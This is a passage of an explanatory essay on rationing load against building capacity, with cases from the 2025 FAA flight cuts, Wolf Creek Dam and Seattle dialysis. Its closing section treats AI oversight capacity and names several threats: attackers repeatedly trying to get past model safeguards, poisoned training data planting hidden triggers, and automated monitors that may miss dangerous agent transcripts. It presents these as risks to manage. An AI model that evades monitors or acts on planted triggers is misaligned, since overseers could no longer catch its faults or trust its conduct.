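| Wednesday 12 | 6% | 4 | 13 |
| Thursday 13 | 6% | | 4 |
| Friday 14 | 6% | 3 | 6 |
| Saturday 15 | 3% | | 8 |
| Sunday 16 | 3% | 1 | |

The limit ended because controllers came back to work. FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) explains that staffing had returned towards normal and stayed at a sufficient level. A 6% cut in flights could hardly have caused the 86% fall in triggers between 8 and 11 November. Most of that fall came before the shutdown ended, so controllers seem to have returned once they expected to be paid. Capacity could recover within days because the controllers were already trained.

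The same-day counts were incomplete. DOT's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025), which announced the freeze at 6%, cited four triggers for that day. Two days later, the FAA (2025) gave that day's total as 13, up from the day before. The announcement reducing the cut to 3% cited three triggers for 14 November, which the FAA (2025) later revised to six. The single trigger announced for 16 November, when the decision was made to end the order, may also have been an undercount. Triggers still fell sharply after 8 November, but the revisions show how easily an agency can relax a limit based on data from only part of a day.

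### Was there good evidence for the cuts?

A staffing trigger records a shortage of controllers and the action taken to deal with it, not a near collision or an error. The FAA relied on other data for evidence of danger, including confidential reports from pilots and controllers, which it said showed increased stress on the system. It also said in the order that delays were growing and that unpredictable shortages were making controllers tired.

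The FAA did not publish these data. The Air Current reported that senior airline officials doubted the safety case and that the final order came out only 12 hours before the cuts began. AviationPros' *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts* reports that other critics asked whether the cuts were partly meant to pressure Democrats into a budget deal. A spokesperson answered that the department trusted the FAA's nonpolitical safety team.

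House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) accepted that the FAA had to address any growing risk, and noted that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had said such action was needed. But they asked why the FAA had chosen 10% and these 40 airports, and what threshold it used to change the cuts. Bedford replied in a December letter that the usual ways of slowing traffic had no longer been enough. The government had still not released its full risk assessment then, according to Gulf Times.

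In the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic controllers warn flight cuts won't ease shutdown strain* (2025), three current controllers and one who had recently left made the opposite complaint, that even a 10% cut was much too small. They described six-day weeks, compulsory overtime and shortages that had begun long before the shutdown. Four anonymous people can't speak for a whole workforce, but their objection has some merit. If a shift of ten controllers loses three and flights fall by 6%, each of the remaining seven has about 34% more traffic than before (0.94/0.7 ≈ 1.34). Only the daily measures, such as holding planes on the ground, could have removed that extra traffic.

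The FAA was probably right to limit flights, because unpredictable staff shortages and tired controllers are dangerous and the limit was easy to reverse. It has not shown that 10% was the right number, or that the smaller cuts it imposed prevented any accidents. Confidential reports are valuable because people can admit mistakes without fear, so the FAA had good reason to withhold the reports themselves. It could still have published monthly totals for each airport without exposing anyone.

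The cuts were also expensive. Sununu (2025), in *Flying on Empty*, gives figures for the members of Airlines for America, the trade group he leads. From 1 October to early November, they had more than 30,000 delays caused by staffing and about 400 cancellations. From 7 to 12 November, they had more than 15,600 such delays and 7,100 cancellations, which disrupted 2.3 million passengers. Delays rose from roughly 800 to 2,600 a day even as airlines cancelled flights, presumably because staffing was at its worst. Sununu estimates that cuts of 10% would have cost the American economy up to $580 million a day. Airlines had an interest in a high estimate, but even the 6% cut required them to cancel flights at about 13 times the normal rate.

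Airlines stopped complying before the order ended. On the last full day they cancelled 0.25% of flights instead of the required 3%, according to Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* (2026). The FAA closed its investigation in May 2026 without seeking fines. It found every airline but one in "substantial compliance" and gave that one a warning. Leniency did little harm when staffing had already recovered, but airlines may take the next emergency limit less seriously.

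### Years: do limits weaken the pressure to build?

Congress could bring experienced controllers back by paying them, but the FAA needs years to fix its older shortage. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports shortages at critical facilities over the past ten years. In late 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general found 20 of 26 critical facilities below the FAA's threshold of 85% staffing. The FAA paused training during the Covid pandemic, so new controllers took longer to qualify. It hired 2,026 controllers in the 2025 fiscal year and plans to hire at least 8,900 through 2028.

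Over such a period, a limit may reduce the pressure to build, because a limit that works removes the delays and near misses that would persuade politicians to pay for more capacity. Those who keep their places may also come to like the limit, as the two biggest airlines at O'Hare liked the extension of the airport's cap.

New York provides only weak evidence on whether limiting flights reduces the pressure to hire controllers. Starting in October 2023, airlines reduced their flights there by 10% because important facilities had too few controllers. Two years later, Sununu still called the national shortage one of the biggest obstacles to the industry's growth. The limit may have weakened the pressure to hire, but two years may also have been too short for new controllers to qualify. It's impossible to separate the two explanations without a similar region that had no limit.

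The history of spending gives more support to the worry. The plan to replace old air traffic equipment gained momentum after a collision near Washington in January 2025 and a series of technical failures at Newark, Gulf Times reports. Congress provided $12.5 billion, and the administration wanted another $20 billion. *Trump administration seeks to deflect responsibility for nationwide ground stop* (Landers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 flights halted nationwide for the longest period since September 2001. Router failures apparently caused the halt, and within three days the administration was pressing for $50 billion, according to *Questions surround FAA spending as it seeks $50 billion in funding* (Miller, 2026). Democrats asked what had happened to the billions already approved.

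If funding tends to follow visible failures, a limit that prevents them may delay the funding. Managers who impose a limit should therefore secure the funds for expansion at the same time, while the danger is still obvious. Airlines still lobbied for new equipment and more controllers throughout this period, so the limits did not satisfy them.

The pressure also depends on who suffers from the limit. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in early 2024, the FAA capped production of the aircraft. In late 2025, it allowed Boeing to exceed that cap. Boeing lost sales while the cap lasted and could improve its own factories, so it had a reason and the means to fix the problem. A shortage of controllers mostly hurts airlines and passengers, who can't hire or train them.

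### Users who agree to switch off

Large electricity users such as data centres can also help with a long lead time by agreeing in advance to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Demand covered by such an agreement is called a *curtailable load*. A utility may be able to connect a new customer who agrees to this years before it can build another power station, because most grids reach capacity for only a small part of the year.

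Suppose a grid has a safe limit of 80,000 megawatts. Its load reaches that limit at the yearly peak but exceeds 78,000 megawatts for only 60 hours a year. A data centre that needs 2,000 megawatts at all times would have to wait for new generation. If it agreed to switch off during those 60 hours, it could connect now and would lose 0.7% of its running time. If a new power station took five years to come online, the data centre would lose 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, over that time instead of the full five years.

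This arrangement lets users plan for load shedding. An emergency cut can leave a family without heating, while a data centre with notice can postpone some work or move it elsewhere. The first users to join have the easiest terms. A second data centre of the same size would have to switch off whenever the original load rose above 76,000 megawatts, perhaps for 250 hours a year, and a third would have to switch off even more often.

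The hours when a company must switch off may also come all at once. In Texas in 2021 the shortage lasted for days, and a company that can stop for two hours may have customers who can't wait three days. The grid operator therefore needs to test that the company can switch off, preferably with a switch the operator controls. Otherwise the utility will have connected the company on the basis of a promise, and may have to disconnect households if the company breaks it.

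Flexible demand can postpone new power stations, but not indefinitely if demand keeps growing. It can also weaken the case for building them, since each new user fits on the existing grid for a while. One remedy is to state in the connection agreement when the utility will provide firm supply and who will pay for it.

### How temporary limits end

A *release condition* is a stated result that must be achieved before managers will relax or lift a limit. Some developers also set release conditions for AI models. The FAA's November order remained in force until the agency cancelled it, which it expected to do once Congress had restored funding and it was confident that stress on the system had "adequately decreased". Anyone could check whether funding had been restored, but the FAA published no number for the decrease in stress, so that condition depended on its judgement.

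The FAA could have used the trigger counts to set one, for example by promising to lift the cuts after three complete days with fewer than ten triggers, about the normal level. The counts for 13, 14 and 15 November were four, six and eight, so this rule would have allowed the order to end on 16 November, a day before it did. It would also have answered the question about thresholds in advance. The rule is easy to design with hindsight, and a real one would need an exception for new dangers that the count doesn't measure.

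When a limit has a fixed end date, the agency has to act to extend it, and must usually explain why, whereas otherwise those who want the limit lifted have to persuade the agency to act. However, a date can't ensure that the system is ready. If flight limits had expired automatically on 8 November, they would have ended on the day with the most staffing triggers. A review date therefore suits a safety limit better than an automatic end, as long as the agency has to publish its data at each review.

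Setting a number or a date doesn't create capacity, so somebody must also have the responsibility and the money to build it. The FAA can recruit controllers, but only Congress can guarantee their pay. The FAA's target of 8,900 new controllers measures hiring, but trainees can't relieve a crowded sector until they qualify to work it. A release condition for a limit like New York's should therefore count the qualified controllers available on each shift, and the FAA should report that number while the limit lasts.

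## When limiting demand is the better choice

Managers of an overfull system have to decide how much load to admit today and whether to pay for more capacity later. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. A comparison of the costs shows why a manager may sensibly limit demand now and still expand later.

### Comparing the costs

In a hypothetical system, demand exceeds the safe limit by 20 units a day, and each unit is worth $1,000 to the person who wants it. Refusing all 20 costs $20,000 a day. Admitting them adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm, an expected cost of $100,000 a day. The managers should therefore ration demand until they have more capacity.

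New capacity would let them admit the 20 units safely and save the $20,000 a day that rationing costs. They should build it if it costs less than that per day, and otherwise keep the limit. Capacity that lasts 20 years is worth building at $73 million, which comes to $10,000 a day before interest and wages, but not at $219 million, which comes to $30,000 a day.

The limit already removes the expected loss of $100,000 for $20,000, so spending $30,000 a day to remove the same loss is not a bargain.

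Let E be the excess demand, v the value of each unit, p the added daily chance of an accident, H the harm it would do and K the daily cost of new capacity. The managers should ration today if

vE < pH

and build if K is smaller than both vE and pH. Changing the numbers produces every combination of answers:

| Value of a unit | Daily chance of accident | Cost of rationing | Cost of overload | Cost of capacity | Today | Later |
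|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Ration | Build |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | Ration | Keep the limit |
| $6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | Admit everyone | Build |
| $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | Admit everyone | Don't build |

By this calculation, the limit is too strict in the last two rows, and the managers should raise it openly. However, the calculation adds together losses that fall on different people. People who live near a dangerous plant may reasonably refuse a risk that benefits only its customers.

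Managers seldom know p, but they only need to judge whether it exceeds a threshold, which is easier than estimating it. With units worth $1,000, rationing is cheaper whenever p is above 1 in 50,000.

Managers can also admit part of the excess. Suppose the expected harm from x extra units is $250 × x², which again gives $100,000 for 20 units. The first extra unit adds $250 of harm, the second $750 and the third $1,250. Since turning away a unit costs $1,000, the managers should admit two and turn away 18, which lowers the total cost from $20,000 to $19,000 a day.

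### Six conditions

Without such figures, managers can still ask which way the costs are likely to lean.

| | Favours a limit | Favours building |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from overload | Rises steeply or is permanent | Rises gently and can be repaired |
| Lead time | Long | Short |
| The least urgent uses | Can wait | Cannot wait |
| Load | Managers can measure it and enforce a limit | Users can evade a limit |
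| People turned away | Do nothing more dangerous instead | Do something more dangerous |
| New capacity | Nobody can verify it before it is needed | Managers can test it first |

When harm rises steeply above the safe limit, even a small excess does a lot of damage, which is why a cap works better than a price in Weitzman's analysis. Permanent harm is worse still, because managers can't undo it. But rationing can also do permanent harm, such as when a full hospital turns away an emergency patient.

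When new capacity takes years to add, limiting demand is the only safe way to operate until it is ready. But if demand is sure to last, the long lead time is also a reason to start expanding at once. This is the case with the shortage of American air traffic controllers, which no limit on flights will cure.

Rationing does little harm when people can wait. A planned hip operation can be postponed for a month while the ward treats emergencies. But if the shortage lasts five years, the same rule leaves a patient unable to walk for that long. Managers therefore need to compare how long each use can wait with how long it takes to add capacity.

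A limit that users can evade mostly restricts the honest ones. But a limit can be enforced without a central authority, as on the internet, where the software on each computer limits that computer's traffic.

Displaced demand adds to the cost of rationing. If each of the 20 people turned away in the invented system did $3,000 of harm elsewhere, rationing would cost $80,000 a day, which is still less than the cost of overload. Overload would be cheaper only if the harm exceeded $4,000 per person.

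Capacity that managers can't test may be missing when they need it. London's Nightingale hospital, for example, lacked the nurses it needed. But managers can sometimes verify capacity indirectly, as aviation authorities did when they measured altimeter errors instead of waiting for collisions.

Weighing the conditions is better than counting how many hold, because one large drawback can outweigh five small ones. Overload is more harmful when damage rises steeply with load, while rationing is more harmful when uses are urgent or when displaced demand creates danger elsewhere. Doubts about new capacity reduce the expected benefit of building, and so does induced demand if managers drop the limit once the capacity opens.

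### The value of keeping the choice open

Managers can usually lift a limit later, which is another advantage that the daily sums leave out. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*. An early paper on the idea, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can justify some restriction of it.

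Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model using a tract of land. In each of two periods the owner can preserve the land or develop it, and development is permanent. She doesn't yet know what either choice will be worth in the second period, but she will find out when it begins. The expected values of waiting and of developing at once are

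V(wait) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

V(develop) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, 0 stands for preserved land and 1 for developed land, θ is whatever the owner doesn't yet know, and E is the average over the possibilities. Only the first line contains a maximum, because an owner who has developed the land has no choice left.

Suppose development would bring $10 million in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to bring a gain of $50 million or a loss of $40 million, an average gain of $5 million. Preserved land brings nothing in either period. Developing at once is worth 10 + 5 = $15 million. An owner who waits will learn which outcome to expect and develop only if it is the gain, so waiting is worth half of $50 million, or $25 million. If she had to choose without knowing the outcome, waiting would be worth only $5 million. The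 difference of $20 million is the option value. It can't be negative, since an owner can always ignore what she learns.

Load limits fit the model imperfectly because development is certain to be permanent, whereas managers who exceed a safe limit one day can return below it the next, unless an accident has already happened. The argument is strongest where an accident is fairly likely and would remove most later choices.

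Construction can also be irreversible. The OECD's guidance on option value cites fishing fleets as an example of equipment that owners can't readily convert to another use. A runway is at least as hard to convert. If future demand is uncertain, managers may do well to keep a limit in place for a year and see whether demand lasts before they pay for a new runway.

Fisher points out that waiting is valuable only to people who learn something from it and can still act on what they learn. A limit that managers impose without collecting data has drawbacks but no option value. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and may eliminate the chance to act. If waiting permanently destroyed $12 million of benefits, the owner in the example would expect only $13 million from waiting, and she should develop at once.

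Calling one of the harms irreversible, then, isn't enough. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A lost summer of boating can't be recovered, but it is a much smaller loss than a flooded city.

### Wolf Creek Dam

The US Army Corps of Engineers had to weigh those two losses at Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky. The dam, completed in 1952, is 258 feet high and holds back Lake Cumberland, the ninth largest reservoir in the United States. Most of the dam is an earth embankment on limestone, a rock in which water can open channels. In the late 1960s, muddy water appeared below the dam and two sinkholes opened near the foot of the embankment, because water was carrying away soil from inside the dam.

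The Corps pumped in grout as an emergency measure, then built a concrete wall down through the embankment in the late 1970s. The wall slowed the leaks but did not stop them. According to Water Power Magazine, studies in 2004 and 2005 concluded that the wall did not go deep enough into the rock or far enough to the side. The Corps put the dam in its highest risk class and planned a second wall.

Claims Journal (2013) reports that a dam failure would have flooded communities along the Cumberland River as far as Nashville. In 2007 the Corps lowered the lake by about 40 feet, to 680 feet above sea level. Here the load is the water pressure on the dam, and the demand is for a fuller lake for boaters, towns and power companies.

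Nearly every condition favoured a limit. Harm would have been sudden and permanent, and the second wall took about six years to build. Most boating and some power generation could wait. The Corps could read the water level from a gauge and control it by releasing water. Boaters who went to another lake put nobody in greater danger, though replacement electricity may have caused some pollution. The first wall had also shown how hard it was to verify a repair deep underground.

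Even so, the low lake was expensive. *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to Continue Elevation 680 at Lake Cumberland*, a 2007 Corps statement published by the State of Tennessee, lists effects on hydropower, water supply, water quality, recreation and navigation. The Corps announced the next year's level early so that businesses could plan, but marinas still lost trade, according to the Office of U.S. Rep. Hal Rogers, the local congressman. The level was also a compromise, because it left just enough water for the dam to keep generating electricity.

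Keeping the lake low permanently might not have made the dam safe. The Corps still considered the dam high-risk with the lake at 680 feet. Erosion can also lower a dam's capacity over time, so a limit that was strict enough in 2007 might not have been strict enough in 2030. *Wolf Creek Dam Safety Project* (Getty, 2014), presented at a regional meeting, reports that the Corps had received $593.7 million for the project by April 2014. Spread over 50 years, that is about $33,000 a day before interest. If a low lake had made the dam safe, the wall would have been worth building only if the lost power, water and tourism cost more than that.

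The dam held, but nobody can tell whether it would have failed with a full lake. Limiting the lake's level was still a sensible decision, given what the Corps knew in 2007 and how many people lived downstream.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

In Seattle in the 1960s, by contrast, people turned away from dialysis were certain to die. Dialysis machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960 each treatment destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could treat a patient only a few times. The Seattle doctor Belding Scribner then devised a tube that stayed in the patient's arm and let doctors connect the machine repeatedly. His first long-term patient lived for eleven more years.

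The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2009). Doctors ruled out children, people over 45 and anyone with complicating illnesses. An anonymous committee of seven local people chose among the rest. Christopher Blagg, who later directed the center, said that 30 patients applied in its first 13 months and doctors judged 17 medically acceptable. The committee accepted ten, and the other seven died (quoted in Healio's *Seattle nephrologist and dialysis pioneer Christopher R. Blagg, MD, FRCP, dies*, 2022).

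Committee members considered a lottery at their first meeting but decided to weigh each patient's age, family, income, education and prospects. In one session that *Life* magazine described in 1962, they had to choose two of five patients. They picked a businessman who was active in his church and an aircraft worker with six children over a chemist, an accountant and a housewife. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier objected in a 1967 law review article that such choices reflected middle-class prejudice, and that almost any other rule would be fairer. One member, the pastor John Darrah, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that he had at first wanted to decline the invitation.

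With three machines, the center had to limit how many patients it treated. In *The Treatment of Chronic Uremia*, a talk from about 1965, Scribner recalled that patients who received too little dialysis in the early days lost weight, vomited and died. If the center had divided treatment for nine people among 17, each would have received about half as much, and the center might have saved fewer people.

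The case for building more capacity was just as strong. By the time of Scribner's talk, one nurse could treat four patients at once, and moving dialysis out of hospital operating rooms had cut the yearly cost per patient from at least $20,000 to $10,000 (about $68,000 in 2009 dollars). Many people would think a year of life worth that price, but few families could pay it. Sanford describes a woman who needed treatment and whose husband earned $4,000 a year. So although the center was right to ration the three machines it had, society should have provided more.

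Expanding dialysis quickly also carried risks. Scribner surveyed dialysis programmes around the world and counted 28 deaths among 95 patients, three-quarters of them in a programme's first year. He blamed poor preparation, though some programmes were so new that few deaths could have come later. But nearly all 95 patients would have died without dialysis, so even the hurried programmes saved most of their patients. New capacity that nobody had fully verified was much better than none. Waiting to learn more was not justified either, because patients who died in 1962 could not benefit from what doctors learned by 1965.

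The limit also increased the pressure to expand capacity, perhaps because the public could see who was being harmed. Magazines and television publicised the committee's work, and one small town held pancake breakfasts to pay for a young milkman's treatment. Rettig (1991) reports in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* that Wilbur Mills, one of the most powerful members of Congress, received calls from people who were about to die. Flight limits, by contrast, spread smaller losses over many passengers, and nobody can identify who would have been harmed in the accidents they prevent.

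Dialysis capacity grew well before Congress took over the cost. Blagg recounts in *The History of Home Hemodialysis* that doctors began treating patients at home in the early 1960s, mainly to save money. The number of Americans on dialysis rose from under 1,000 in the mid-1960s to about 10,000 in 1972, according to Rettig. Seattle's committee stopped selecting patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone eligible. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law extending Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, to most people with kidney failure.

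One Senate aide asked why Congress should pay for kidney patients and not for the long-term treatment of cancer. A colleague, James Mongan, answered that with kidney failure, money alone determined whether people lived or died. His answer is a good reason to expand capacity, but the aide's objection still matters because money spent on new capacity can't be used for anything else.

The cost was far higher than anyone had predicted. Sanford reports that spending rose from $229 million for 16,000 patients in 1974 to $23.9 billion for 437,000 patients in 2007. In 1974 dollars, spending per patient fell slightly, from about $14,300 to $13,000, so the growth came from treating 27 times as many people. Rationing had hidden part of this demand, because doctors had set strict medical criteria while machines were scarce. Managers who plan new capacity by counting the people they turned away may therefore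 build too little.

Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, argues that the dialysis programme has grown too large. He cites a study of patients over 75 with other severe illnesses, in which dialysis did not improve survival by a statistically significant amount compared with gentler care. If that is right, some of the newest capacity goes to people it hardly helps. Limiting dialysis by medical benefit might make sense for these patients, even though it was indefensible to let otherwise healthy 30-year-olds die for lack of a machine.

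### A cap that rises with demonstrated capacity

Managers can combine a limit with expansion by raising the limit only as fast as they demonstrate new capacity. At Wolf Creek, workers finished the last of the second wall's 1,197 piles on 6 March 2013, 239 days ahead of schedule. The Corps first raised the lake's maximum level from 680 to 705 feet, and returned to normal operation only after an order of 25 March 2014. Water Power Magazine reports that engineers tested the dam's performance at each stage.

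A simple rule for such a cap is

cap = (1 − m) × C

where C is the highest load that managers have shown they can handle, and m is the share they keep in reserve. In the invented airspace, C is 110 flights an hour and the cap is 100, so m is about 9%. New sectors should raise C to 143 and the cap to 130. If only some of the new controllers qualify, and exercises in a simulator show that the team can handle 121, the cap should rise to 110 and stay there until more of them are ready.

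Where no simulator is good enough, managers have to raise the real load in small steps. Suppose the new sectors can safely take only 115 flights an hour, though everyone expects 130. If managers go straight to 130, they will exceed the true limit by 15. If they add five flights a month, they will exceed it by only five when signs of trouble appear at 120. But if 130 proves safe, six monthly steps from 105 to 130 will have turned away an average of 12.5 flights an hour that the airspace could have taken.

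Raising the load in steps helps only if managers can detect problems before they cause an accident. If the daily chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99.7% chance of getting through a month at the new load without one, so an accident-free month is almost no evidence of safety. Managers have to measure earlier signs, such as seepage through a dam or controllers' errors, and decide in advance which readings will stop the next increase. Some faults develop too slowly to show up while the load is being raised. The first wall at Wolf Creek stood for about 25 years before the Corps concluded that it was inadequate, so the Corps needs to keep monitoring the second one long after the lake is full.

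Managers also have to lower the cap when capacity falls, sometimes within days, as the FAA did when it cut flights in November 2025. This may be hard to do if they have promised users that the cap will rise steadily, so they should say from the start that it can go down.

Lifting a limit can itself cause harm, because people and wildlife adapt to the limit. Before the Corps refilled Lake Cumberland, it had to consult the federal wildlife agency about the duskytail darter, an endangered fish in a river that feeds the lake. The low water had presumably left more of the river flowing freely. According to Getty, the agency's terms included capturing and holding some of the fish and monitoring the river for five to seven years.

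Under this kind of cap, an operator that profits from a higher load has a good reason to add capacity, because each addition that passes its tests lets it serve more users. It has an equally good reason to make those tests easy, so someone who gains nothing from the extra load should set the tests and judge the results.

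## What demand and capacity mean for powerful AI systems

A company with enough computers can start thousands more copies of an AI model within minutes, but it needs months to hire and train people to check what those copies do. Data centres determine how many requests the company can answer, but safety depends on its *oversight capacity*, the amount of AI activity that people and their tools can test, monitor, review and respond to.

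The load on that capacity is the *deployment volume*, or how much people use the system, counted in users, requests or copies running at once. Suppose a company's programmers want AI to write 1,200 software changes a day. Reviewers can read at most 1,100, and managers think the reviewers get careless above 1,000. The safe limit is then 1,000 changes a day, even if the company's computers could produce more.

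### What a company can limit

The simplest limit is on the number of users, which makes it easier to know who they are. A limit on requests restricts how often each user can try to get around the model's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have a 6.7% chance. An attacker would then succeed 97% of the time with fifty attempts, but 19% of the time if their account was closed after three. This calculation leaves out that real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts.

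A company can also limit how many copies run at once. This matters most for *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or code editor. Fewer agents produce less work for reviewers to check and can do less damage before somebody notices a fault.

Each agent's permissions can be narrow or wide. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the system only answers prompts, and at level 1 a person confirms each use of a tool. At level 3 the system works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. At level 4 it can acquire resources or start further agents, so capping the number of copies would do little to limit how many agents are running.

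Finally, a company can limit capability by giving the public a weaker model than it gives approved customers, or by not building a stronger one yet. *Access limits* are rules on who may use a system or which of its functions they may use.

### What these limits protect

Each kind of limit relieves some parts of oversight capacity more than others.

| Part of oversight capacity | What it is for | What uses it up |
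|---|---|---|
| Misuse detection | Spotting users with harmful aims | Users and requests |
| Human review | Checking the AI's work before it takes effect | Copies, and how fast they work |
| Independent testing | Finding dangerous abilities before release | New models and new abilities |
| Incident response | Stopping a fault and repairing the damage | Copies, and what each may do |
| Society's ability to adapt | Repairing weaknesses that AI could exploit | The level of capability, and how many people have it |

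As with beds and nurses, the scarcest resource sets the safe limit, so a company can limit the wrong thing. Testers may need six weeks to examine a new model whether ten people or ten million will use it. If testing is the bottleneck, capping users doesn't shorten the work, but more testers and better access for them would help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its own employees have.

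The number of copies can also be the wrong thing to limit. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* describes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Since a single agent did this, narrower permissions would probably have helped more than running fewer agents.

### When reviewers fall behind

Some harm grows with the amount of work that nobody has checked. If reviewers can read R changes a day and find every mistake in them, and a share e of the other changes contain a serious mistake, then at any volume V above R the number of serious mistakes that get through each day is

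M = e × (V − R)

With R at 1,100 and e at 1%, one serious mistake a day gets through at a volume of 1,200 changes and two get through at 1,300, so an 8% increase in volume doubles the harm.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a real software company that went through such an increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

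Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, though this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers had to handle the extra work whatever its cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

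| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and only approvals without comment increased, so the company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review. Careful review also became slower. Before the rise in volume, 90% of pull requests with a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

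The product did not suddenly get worse, as far as He and colleagues can tell. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and a slightly smaller share of all pull requests were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If unreviewed changes were as dangerous as the formula assumes, reverts should have become more common.

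Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of the mistakes, the human approvals had never caught many, or the mistakes haven't been found yet. The merge rate is weak evidence because a careless reviewer merges bad changes too. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, but the total number of pull requests rose faster. None of these measures includes security flaws or outages. The study therefore shows that reviewers at one company unusually keen on AI were overloaded, but not that the overload did harm. The company could find out more by having engineers carefully read a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed.

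Anthropic has gone much further in the same direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second, and blocked one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

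If a person needed an hour for each transcript, reading all 100,000 in a week would take 2,500 full-time staff, while reading fifty would take one or two. Safety here depends mainly on how well the software ranks the transcripts, because nobody will read a dangerous one that it ranks 51st. Nobody can tell from the numbers of blocked actions and flagged transcripts how many dangerous cases the monitors missed.

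### When one misuse is enough

A single person can cause other kinds of harm. Someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon might kill thousands of people, even if every other user behaved well. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 review that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out this kind of misuse.

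Let p be the chance that a given user causes such a disaster within a year, and n the number of users. If the users act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows p for any real model. With an invented value of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Users | Chance of at least one disaster |
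|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If a company with ten million users turned away one million of them, it would reduce the risk from 99.995% to 99.988%. To bring the risk below 1%, it could admit only about 10,000 people, or one in a thousand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, far more than in this example.

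Screening users works much better than admitting fewer of them at random. Suppose that ten of the ten million users are dangerous. If the company admits a random half of all users, about five dangerous ones will remain. If it instead uses a check that stops 99% of dangerous users and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, the chance that any dangerous user remains is about 10%, and the company refuses about 500,000 people instead of five million. Misuse detection that stops 99% of harmful attempts has the same effect, since it divides p by 100. These percentages are invented too, and a real check may do far worse, because a dangerous user can borrow or steal an approved account.

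The formula can also understate the value of small cuts, because it reflects only whether a disaster happens at all. If ten users would each carry out a separate fraud, halving the number of users spares about half the victims, even though some fraud remains almost certain. Small cuts are nearly worthless only when the first misuse does most of the damage, as the release of a contagious disease might.

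### Identical copies fail together

Users and copies are not independent of one another. When one attacker publishes a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, p rises for everyone who reads about it. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues in 2025 found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. Every copy of that model would respond to the same phrase.

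Suppose a million agents each have a one in a million chance of a serious failure on a given day. The expected number of failures is then one per day, whether or not the agents fail independently. If they do, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail on a given day, but more than three or four rarely will. If every failure comes from a single flaw they all share, there is a one in a million chance that all million will fail at once, and otherwise none will.

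If agents fail independently, a cap of 1,000 agents lowers the daily chance of any failure to 0.1%. If they share a flaw, the cap leaves that chance unchanged but limits the accident to 1,000 agents, which a response team may be able to shut down. Real failures will be somewhere between these two cases. A company should therefore consider how many agents it could stop at once, as well as how many its reviewers can supervise on a normal day.

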